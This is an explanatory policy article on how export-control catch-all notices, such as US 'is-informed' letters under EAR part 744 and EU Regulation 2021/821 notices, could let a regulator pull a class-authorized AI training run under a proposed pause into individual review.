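# Catch-all notices that call an already authorized AI training run into individual review

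## Class authorizations for AI training and why they need a catch-all

A catch-all notice is an official message telling a named party that it now needs an individual licence for something it could previously do without one. Such notices come from export control law, which governs the goods and technology that may leave a country. Governments publish lists of items that need a licence. A catch-all control extends the licence requirement to unlisted items when they are intended for a specified dangerous use or user, and a notice applies that requirement to one company and its dealings. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends these notices, known as "is-informed" letters.

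Catch-all notices, which are already part of export control law, could also matter for AI training. Several proposals would have governments pause the training of the most powerful AI systems but leave much other training legal. Some of that other training could go ahead under a class authorization, which gives advance permission to every training run that meets stated conditions, without a separate application. A regulator who grants class authorizations will eventually find a run that meets the conditions but still looks dangerous. A catch-all notice could call that run into individual review, which would end in a licence, a licence with conditions, or a refusal. As of December 2026, no regulator operates such a scheme for AI training, and the pause is only a proposal.

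### Training runs and what a pause would forbid

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data across an enormous collection. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed at a task. A training run is one such computation, and its size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP.

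*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty for a pause, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. No government has adopted the treaty, and its drafters call their numbers best guesses.

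The draft regulates training according to how many FLOP it uses. Below a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach, anyone may train without oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and give the treaty's technical agency access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so it would have been prohibited. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to prevent substantial upgrades to existing models.

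Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They limited FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, whereas computation is fairly easy to define and count. Most of the problems with class authorizations start from using computation as a substitute for ability.

### Permission in advance or run by run

The draft already contains something close to a class authorization, because it makes every training run under 10^22 FLOP legal in advance, with size as the only condition. Runs in the band above that get individual review, but the technical agency may make carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Either the United States or China may veto a carve-out. A carve-out may let a run exceed the Strict Threshold under the agency's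 oversight, or create a "presumption of approval" for runs between the two thresholds.

Under a presumption, someone still has to approve the run. A full class authorization would remove that step, so the developer would check that the run meets the conditions, file a declaration and start. Scher and colleagues do not go that far for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A working regulator might, because individual review under the draft ties up two countries' inspectors at the training site, and each application opens a company's code and data to outsiders. For a model that reads chest scans, the review would probably reach a result that nobody had doubted.

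When every run needs a licence, an unconvinced regulator can block a run by withholding the licence. The drawback of a class authorization is that the runs it covers proceed by default, so a dangerous one will go ahead unless someone notices it and has the power to intervene.

### What a boundary drawn in advance lets through

A developer has to be able to tell whether a run qualifies for a class, and an inspector has to be able to check, so the conditions will be observable features such as total FLOP, the declared field of use, the kind of data and the size of the chip cluster. A run that meets these conditions may still be dangerous because of something they don't cover.

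The risk of a training run may lie in its purpose. A model that predicts which molecules bind to a human protein can help design drugs or poisons. Two developers could file identical declarations for such a model, with the same FLOP figure and type of data, even if one planned to design drugs and the other poisons.

A more efficient training method can also let a run produce a more capable model than its class was meant to allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft therefore restricts runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the code against it. A class authorization lacks that protection if nobody reads the code beforehand. A developer could then use an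 unpublished technique with a similar efficiency gain in a "medical" run and stay within every numerical limit.

Models that perform similarly after pre-training can differ in their final capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pre-training. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at pre-training would have missed this difference.

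Longer lists of conditions would close some of these gaps, but each added condition would also be observable and published. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects organisations with an economic stake to put substantial effort into meeting a treaty's formal conditions, regardless of the intent behind them. Finke is discussing conditions for relaxing a pause, but the incentive looks the same for a developer who wants to qualify for a class.

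### Why a FLOP limit goes out of date

A boundary set in FLOP works only as long as a given amount of computation produces roughly a given level of capability. Better data and algorithms keep raising that level, so a fixed boundary allows increasingly capable models even if every developer is honest. Finke therefore assumes that a compute cap alone will not pause AI development, even if it is below the amounts developers commonly use.

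Recent evidence on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, suggests that the drift may have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then fitted a line with one bend to the figures. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

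A FLOP limit still works if the improvement came from bigger computations, because it catches those. But if developers learned to get more from each operation, a run just under the limit now yields a stronger model than the drafters had in mind. METR's chart plots loss against release date, not FLOP, so it cannot separate the two explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This seems plausible, and it would make the bend less alarming as a forecast. However, a FLOP limit would still miss the gains from that research, because it only counts operations.

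Other problems also make the sevenfold figure a poor guide to how fast a 10^24 limit becomes outdated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The models are also frontier models, far larger than any a pause would permit, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale and more as training grows.

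Still, small runs have improved a great deal too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 3×10^23 FLOP matches what 10^24 FLOP would have achieved about thirteen months earlier. At an illustrative tenfold rate, the interval would be a little over six months.

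Regulators could instead set the boundary by loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, sees value in loss as a measure for pacing AI development and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan also says that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz adds that differences in data and in how models split up text make scores hard to compare between companies. A limit on loss would become outdated in a different way from a limit on FLOP.

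The draft agreement deals with ageing by moving the thresholds. The head of the technical agency may do so immediately if inaction poses a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the coalition's governing council approves it. This suits a general advance in algorithms, but when the worry is about one developer, a lower threshold catches every other developer as well. A power to call a single run into individual review would not affect the rest of the class.

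### How export control met the same problem

Export lists have the same weakness as FLOP limits. They describe items by technical characteristics, and a weapons programme can use plenty of equipment that falls outside the description. For example, an ordinary industrial pump is unlisted even if the buyer makes nerve gas.

The United States responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The administration announced it on 13 December 1990 and published three implementing rules on 13 March 1991, according to a presidential report to Congress in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). The rules added controls on exports that would help a country acquire chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. A White House statement on the new regulations said they applied to exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist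 such a programme. An exporter therefore has to act if they already know about the dangerous use or if the government informs them of it.

In 1991 the Western allies were also shortening the list of controlled goods they shared through COCOM, their Cold War committee. The *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* record that the partners agreed individual countries would go on controlling items dropped from the list if these could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. Governments thus freed a whole category of trade but kept control over the dangerous cases within it. A regulator granting class authorizations for AI training would want much the same arrangement.

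By 1994 US law had both the list and the catch-all. According to a report on nuclear-related exports by the GAO, the audit agency of Congress, an exporter needed an individual licence if the item was listed because of its significance for nuclear explosives, if it was listed for some other reason but was going to a nuclear user or use, or if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that it would be used in a forbidden nuclear activity. The last ground depends on facts about the transaction, whatever the item is.

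The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) later aligned the wording of the controls on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological uses across the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS applies. It confirmed that these controls still reach items that are not on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of controlled items. When a commenter objected to the rule's scope, BIS conceded that the controls were broad but said that requiring "knowledge" on the exporter's part kept them targeted. Likewise, the more AI training runs a catch-all could cover, the more depends on the conditions for using it.

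### An invented example: the medical-model run

Suppose a pause like the one in the draft agreement is in force, with an added class authorization for new medical models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. A developer declares a run of 3×10^23 FLOP under this authorization. The model is trained from scratch, because post-training an existing model with that much compute would exceed the draft's 10^23 FLOP cap.

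The developer uses 512 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which the draft sets at 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of this peak. The cluster then performs

512 × 989×10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 2.03×10^17 FLOP per second,

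and the run takes

3×10^23 ÷ 2.03×10^17 ≈ 1.48 million seconds, or about 17 days.

If the declaration arrives on the day training begins, the regulator has those 17 days to become suspicious, gather evidence, reach a decision and deliver a notice. The developer completes almost 6% of the run each day. If the notice arrived on the tenth day, the run would be more than half finished, and the developer would already have a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. A developer with ten times as many chips at the same efficiency would finish the run in about 41 hours.

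## How a US "is-informed" letter works

The US catch-all controls are in part 744 of the EAR. Like the 1991 rules, they bind a company that knows of a forbidden use or hears of one from the government. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides for exporters by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, describes two ways of informing a company. BIS can send the company a specific notice, called an "is-informed" letter, or inform everyone at once by publishing a list.

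Part 744 has separate sections for different dangers, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign armed forces. The military section, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, is a good model because paragraph (a) covers knowledge and paragraph (b) covers notices. The US government also cited the risk of military use when it first stopped sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022.

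### What exporters must work out for themselves

Paragraph (a) applies without a letter to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a licence for any of these if it has knowledge that the item is intended, "entirely or in part", for a military end use or military end user in one of seven countries. Knowledge here means actual awareness that this is the case or awareness that it is highly probable.

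For Belarus and Russia, paragraph (a) covers every item subject to the EAR. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only items listed in a supplement, including certain machine tools, lasers, hydraulic fluids and high-performance computers.

The definition of "military end use" covers building an item into military equipment and anything that contributes to developing, producing, operating or repairing such equipment. Military end users include armed forces and national police, along with any person or entity whose "actions or functions are intended to support" a military end use. A private company that repairs army radar sets would therefore be a military end user.

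Suppose an American manufacturer sells an industrial oven to a Chinese company and learns that the buyer will use it to harden tank parts. The oven is not listed in the supplement. Paragraph (a) doesn't require a licence, because for China it covers only items in the supplement. But if BIS informs the manufacturer that the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer must get one, so a letter can create a duty even where full knowledge of the use would not.

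### What BIS can add

Under paragraph (b), BIS may inform a company that particular exports, reexports or transfers need a licence if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of a military end use, of "diversion" to one, or of the item going to a military end user. Paragraph (b) covers the same seven countries as paragraph (a), but BIS is not limited to the items in the supplement and can require a licence even for ordinary items such as office printers.

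The test also depends on the government's assessment, so BIS doesn't have to show that the exporter knew anything. "Unacceptable risk" also seems on its face to require less certainty than "knowledge". Because paragraph (b) covers "diversion", BIS can intervene when an honest buyer plans an ordinary civilian use but BIS has reason to think that the goods will end up elsewhere. It can do so without accusing the exporter or the buyer of lying.

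Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, a senior BIS official, may give specific notice or direct someone else to give it. The main procedural safeguard is that this official has to take responsibility for the decision. The notice may be oral, but BIS must follow it within two working days with a written notice signed by the Deputy Assistant Secretary or a designee. Paragraph (b) doesn't require BIS to hold a hearing first, disclose its evidence or set an expiry date.

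BIS can also notify the public by amending the EAR or publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. One result is the Military End-User List, which names organisations that count as military end users. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations to list. According to the slides by Tongele and colleagues, the list had 57 entries, all in China. Paragraph (b) doesn't require the committee's approval for an individual letter, which helps explain why BIS can act faster on one company's dealings than on an addition to the list.

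BIS has tried to extend some of its published lists to companies not named on them. In September 2025 it issued a rule that covered affiliates of certain listed entities and amended part 744. It then suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so those amendments have no effect at present.

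#### Standing permissions and the licence application

Many exports that would otherwise need a licence go ahead under a licence exception, a published permission that exporters may use if a shipment meets its conditions. Licence exceptions are the closest thing in the EAR to a class authorization for AI training. For transactions under § 744.21, paragraph (c) removes all of them except two provisions of License Exception GOV, which cover certain exports for the US government. An exporter who receives a letter therefore can't rely on any other licence exception, even if the shipment meets its conditions.

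A training regulator would need an equivalent clause in law stating that a notice prevails over a class authorization. Without one, a developer that received a notice could correctly reply that its run still met every condition of the authorization.

The exporter can then apply for a licence. The application must identify § 744.21 as the reason for applying and include all known information about the military end use and end users. This information can help BIS decide a case in which it had concerns but knew too little to reach a decision.

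BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for listed items going to a military use in China. It does the same for items going to such a use that need a licence for any other reason. For Russia and Belarus, its policy is denial, except that it considers basic food and medicine case by case. If a training regulator copied this part of § 744.21, a notice would come close to a ban. The regulator would need a more open standard for reviewing individual AI runs if a licence, possibly with conditions, is to be a realistic outcome.

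#### No letter does not mean no duty

Paragraph (b) says that the absence of BIS notification does not excuse an exporter from paragraph (a). The Military End-User List is not exhaustive for organisations inside the listed countries, so an exporter whose Chinese customer is not on it still has to consider whether that customer is a military end user.

Without this rule, only a letter could create a duty, and an exporter who discovered a military use would have an incentive to keep quiet and hope that BIS never found out. Similarly, if an AI regulator had only a notice power, a developer who learned halfway through a "medical" run that a customer wanted the model for weapons could keep quiet and continue training until the regulator found out and sent a notice.

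#### A wide power over a short list of dangers

BIS can use § 744.21(b) for any item, but only for military end uses and end users connected with the seven countries. It can't use the section because a product would help a foreign competitor or because the buyer mistreats its workers. For missiles or nerve agents, BIS has to use a different section, with its own list of restricted activities. For chemical and biological weapons, the list runs from design and development through production to stockpiling and repair.

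Lawmakers writing a notice power for AI training would face the same choice of limits. They could let the power cover every run, whatever its size or declared field, because regulators could use it only for listed dangers. But lawmakers would have to write that list in advance. If the law listed only weapons, a regulator could not use the power on a run that seemed likely to produce a model capable of automating AI research, however strong the evidence.

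### Shipments already on their way

In its 2008 rule on end-use controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a sentence to the general provisions of part 744 to cover letters that arrive after goods have shipped. If an export, reexport or transfer is in transit when BIS informs the party that it needs a licence, the party "may not proceed any further with the transaction" until it has one. The shipment must stop even if it was lawful when it began.

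The 2008 sentence lists the notice provisions for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological uses, and for the activities of US persons. It doesn't list § 744.21, so it does not directly authorize stopping a shipment in transit over a military risk. Anyone borrowing the idea for a rule about unfinished activity may have to list every kind of notice the rule covers.

BIS received one public comment on the rule. Among other objections, the commenter called the in-transit sentence unnecessary and undesirable, saying that another provision, § 758.8(b), already covered the point more clearly. BIS replied that § 758.8(b) did not make clear whether a party could apply for a licence after the goods had left the country, and that the new sentence would let a party apply for permission to continue. BIS kept the sentence unchanged.

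I find BIS's reply persuasive.

The 2008 sentence combines the order to stop with a way to get a decision. An order to stop alone would have left the exporter with goods at sea and no procedure for getting them moving again.

In the same 2008 document, BIS included a savings clause for goods that could no longer travel without a licence because of the amendments. Goods already on the dock or en route on 18 November 2008 could continue under the old rules as long as they were exported before 18 December. By contrast, a party whom BIS had informed of a particular danger had to stop at once. The difference makes sense, because a general rule catches many harmless shipments and a notice is supposed to single out a worrying one.

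### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

A notice can impose a licence requirement on a product designed to stay within the published limits, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and kept the chip's processing performance low enough to avoid those controls. In an April 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Nvidia reported that the government had informed it on 9 April that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence. On 14 April, officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

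According to the filing, the government was concerned that the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. Supercomputers come under § 744.23, a section near § 744.21. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory) or its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). The published limits had focused on processing performance, so officials could now act on features that the general rule had left out. This is the main reason a training regulator might want the same power.

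After the notice, Nvidia eventually recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion, less than it had expected because it could reuse some materials. The government began granting some H20 licences in August 2025. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applied, with conditions, to Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents and to less advanced chips, which would seem to include the H20. Exporters still needed a licence but had a better chance of getting one.

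The government had sent Nvidia a similar notice on 26 August 2022. It required a licence, effective immediately, for exports of the company's A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The government cited the risk of a military end use or end user, in the language of § 744.21. Nvidia said that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China might be affected. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also received new requirements, which it said would stop shipments of its MI250 chip to China but not of the less powerful MI100.

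Within days, the government let Nvidia continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, and allowed some A100 exports in support of American customers until March 2023. The letters had evidently covered activities that officials did not want to stop. Six weeks after the first notice, BIS published controls on advanced chips that applied to every exporter.

In 2022, BIS sent letters to individual companies shortly before it issued a general rule. In 2025, it used a letter to cover a chip that the general rule had missed, and it also sent letters to makers of chip-design software. A training regulator could likewise use notices to act before a general rule is ready or to fill a gap in an existing one. If one developer's run exposed a weakness in a class authorization, a notice could hold that run while the regulator rewrote the conditions for everyone.

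### Chips for training someone else's model

The Nvidia and AMD letters restricted hardware, and in May 2025 BIS turned to how customers use it. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau and Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

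BIS described three situations in which existing catch-all controls might require a licence. A company might export chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a customer headquartered in one of these places. A provider that already has the chips might start using them for such training, which BIS counts as an in-country transfer because the end use or end user has changed. Or a US person might support the training, including through a contract, a service or employment.

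BIS tied the licence requirement to knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, so a Chinese customer alone does not trigger it. For military intelligence, BIS cited its *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which covers any item subject to the EAR. Companies may not "self-blind", or avoid learning facts that would trigger the requirement. BIS also said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had not violated the EAR.

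The rules on in-country transfers are especially relevant to AI because they can require a licence when chips are put to a new use, even if they don't move. A data centre in Malaysia could import chips lawfully for one customer and, long after the sale, need a licence to use them for another.

However, knowledge is hard to establish for a general-purpose model. The same language model might be used to write advertisements or summarise intercepted messages, and the customer may not choose between these uses until training is over. A cloud provider can see how many chips the customer rents, but can infer little from that about what the finished model will do. The May 2025 approach therefore works best when there is evidence of how the customer plans to use the model.

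### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's next rule depends much less on the model's purpose. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) created § 744.24, which has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in third countries.

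The rule narrows a long-standing gap. As the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a licence could still rent time on the same chip abroad. Section 744.24 attaches the licence requirement to the chips that supply the computing power, without making the rental itself an export.

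An exporter, reexporter or transferor needs a licence if it knows that advanced computing items will be used in a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have their ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). The supplier must know about the customer's corporate home and the amount of computing power, but it doesn't have to know of a plan to build weapons.

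#### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so its score is

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP,

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents.

The TPP threshold limits capacity, not the size of a training run. At the 40% efficiency assumed for the invented medical run, 758 H100s perform about 3.0×10^17 FLOP a second and would reach 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 39 days. A customer that stayed just below the TPP threshold for a year could do more than nine times that much training. A customer might also exceed the threshold with a much smaller run by using many chips for a short time.

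The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A company therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting 1,000 H100s between two linked buildings. The rule also excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or social media posts, because BIS does not consider them the same national security threat. This exclusion resembles a class authorization based on field of use, and it gives companies a reason to describe their systems as recommenders.

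#### Changes of customer and existing services

Section 744.24 can apply after the first export. If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold, the party making the transfer needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS reviews applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that § 744.21 applies to China.

Data centres that provided such services before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A conditional 30-day savings clause covers shipments en route. As in 2008, BIS gave people time to adjust to a general rule. But Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, so companies may dispute whether the rule changes the law only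 from November onwards.

BIS can also act below the 12 million TPP threshold, because the notice powers elsewhere in part 744 have no such minimum. Suppose the invented medical developer rents its 512 H100s from a data centre abroad. The chips total about 8.1 million TPP, so § 744.24 would not require a licence even if the developer's parent company were Chinese. But if BIS saw an unacceptable risk that the chips would be used to design chemical weapons, it could inform the data centre under § 744.4, which restricts that end use worldwide. On BIS's 2025 reading, this new use of the chips would be a transfer, and the data centre would need a licence.

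### Why a domestic run falls outside these rules

The result changes if an American developer trains the same model in Texas, on chips it bought in the United States. BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions* describes part 744 as a set of prohibitions on exports, reexports and selected transfers. BIS's 2008 definition limits "in-country" transfers to movements within a single foreign country, so buying and running the chips in the United States involves none of the three.

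The controls on US persons come closer, because they regulate help as well as goods. Tongele and colleagues count anyone located in the United States as a US person, and the restricted support can involve entirely foreign items. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to help train a military-intelligence model for a Chinese customer, and that work might well take place in the United States. BIS can also inform US persons that a particular activity, not just a shipment, needs a licence.

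Even then, BIS would be licensing the engineer's support for a forbidden end use. Neither the May 2025 policy nor § 744.24 requires an American company to get a licence to train a model for itself, whether the run uses 10^22 FLOP or 10^26. If the medical developer in Texas had no foreign customer and no known link to weapons, BIS could have serious doubts about the run and still have no export, transfer or support to attach a letter to.

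## How EU authorities inform an exporter that a licence is needed

As under the US rules, no export authority could demand a licence from a company that trained a model in Paris and kept it there, because nothing would leave the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, along with related brokering, technical assistance and transit. Sending software electronically outside the EU counts as an export, and so does making it available online to people there. A company could therefore need a licence to send a finished model to a customer outside the EU.

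The regulation still matches class-authorized training more closely than the EAR does. Its general export authorisations are standing permissions that any qualifying exporter may use, and they stop covering an export once an authority informs the exporter of a specified danger.

The regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, but each state's own "competent authority" grants licences (the regulation calls them authorisations) and sends the notices. The European Commission issues no licences under the regulation.

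### Informed, aware or suspicious

Items in Annex I, the EU's common control list, need a licence anyway. Article 4 covers dual-use items that are not on that list. Under Article 4(1), an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended, wholly or partly, for one of three uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
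- a military end use, if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone earlier exported from a member state without permission.

The military ground is narrower than its US counterpart. BIS can act on any goods if the customer is a military end user. Under Article 4, the goods must go into an item on a military list or help to develop, produce or maintain one. An authority could send a notice about a furnace for a tank factory in an embargoed country, but not, on this ground, about office printers for the same country's army. The list of countries is more flexible, however, because it grows whenever the EU, the UN Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe imposes an arms embargo, while § 744.21 names seven countries.

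Article 4 also doesn't require the notice to be in writing or a senior official to approve it, and it sets no expiry date. Any such safeguards have to come from elsewhere, mainly national law.

Under Article 4(2), an exporter who is aware that an unlisted item is intended for one of the three uses must notify the authority, which then decides "whether or not to make the export concerned subject to authorisation". Under § 744.21, by contrast, an exporter with knowledge needs a licence straight away, so going ahead without one is illegal even if no official has looked at the case.

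The EU approach lets an authority approve a harmless export without a full licence application. Its weakness is that Article 4(2) sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't expressly require the exporter to wait for it. Under the 2009 regulation that this one replaced, the effect of an authority's silence varied by member state, and *The European Union Dual-Use Items Control Regime* (Michel, Caponetti and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the differences. A training regulator would have to settle these points, because a run like the invented medical one would be over in 17 days.

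Article 4(3) lets a member state pass a law requiring a licence if the exporter "has grounds for suspecting" that an item is or may be intended for one of the three dangerous uses. Italy has such a law, but Germany does not. Suppose a company in Milan and a company in Munich each receive an order for the same unlisted pump, and the buyer gives an evasive answer about its intended use. If that answer amounts to grounds for suspicion, the Milan company needs a licence. The Munich company can ship the pump unless it becomes aware of a dangerous use or the German authority sends it a notice.

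The contrast may be less sharp in practice. *Dual-use items*, guidance from the German customs service (Zoll), addresses exporters who are aware that a weapons use is intended "or even merely possible", which seems closer to suspicion than to awareness. But the guidance still refers to the older EC regulation, so it is weak evidence of how German officials read Article 4(2) today.

### Surveillance tools

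Article 5 applies the same structure to human rights abuses, but only for cyber-surveillance items. The European Union defines these as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item once the authority informs it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law.

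An exporter who is aware of such a use must again notify the authority, which decides whether a licence is needed. Under Article 5 this awareness comes from the exporter's "due diligence findings", so exporters seem to be expected to investigate their customers. The Commission published guidelines on how to do this in October 2024. Member states may again require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion.

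Article 5 covers only one type of product, so lawmakers could include a very broad danger without exposing every exporter to it. A lorry that police will use to round up protesters falls outside Article 5, even if the authority knows about the plan. The preamble also treats products for billing, marketing or network security as generally free of the risk. Lawmakers could limit a training rule in the same way, for instance by letting a regulator cite human rights abuses as a ground for reviewing a face-recognition model but not a weather-forecasting model.

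A notice about one sale under Article 5 can also lead to wider controls. When one member state shares information about a licence requirement, the others have 30 working days to review it, and in exceptional cases up to 30 more. If all 27 agree that "essentially identical transactions" should need a licence, the Commission publishes the items concerned and, where appropriate, the destinations, as guidance for every exporter. The states must review the published information at least once a year.

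### National lists, and Germany's in particular

Besides sending individual notices, a member state may use Article 9 to ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must tell the Commission and the other member states its precise reasons, and the Commission publishes the measure. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), which sets out measures that governments have reported, lists 19 member states with controls of this kind and eight without.

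Germany is one of the 19, and its list shows how specific such controls can be. Exporters need a licence for fermenters with a capacity of 10 litres or more if the buyer or destination is in Iran or North Korea. Certain systems for storing telephone call data also need a licence for export to most countries outside the EU.

The German entry for quantum computers is especially relevant to AI training because it combines size with quality. Whether a machine needs a licence depends on its number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and on the error rate of operations on neighbouring pairs of qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is at most 0.01%. For one with 100 to 199 qubits the figure is 0.1%, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. A limit based on FLOP alone doesn't account for quality.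 A regulator could try to do so, for example by setting a lower FLOP limit for more efficient training methods, but it would need a way to measure that efficiency before the run.

Article 10 lets other countries use Germany's list. Poland, for example, reports no Article 9 controls of its own. If a Polish company wants to export a call-data system on the German list, the Polish authority can require a licence by informing the company that the system may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The Commission published a compilation of the national lists in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026), so exporters can check which items could need a licence in this way.

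Article 10 therefore combines a public list with a private notice. The German listing alone does not bind the Polish company, and the Polish authority can't use Article 10 for an item that no member state has listed. If several national regulators enforced a pause, a similar rule would let one regulator act on a type of training run that another had already identified as risky, without making every developer in its own country apply for a licence.

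### Losing a general export authorisation

Annex II of the regulation contains the EU-wide general export authorisations. The most widely used is EU001, which covers nearly all the items in Annex I when they go to any of ten destinations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. An exporter can use EU001 without applying for it. The exporter checks that the shipment meets the conditions, cites EU001 in its customs declaration and tells its national authority that it has started using the authorisation.

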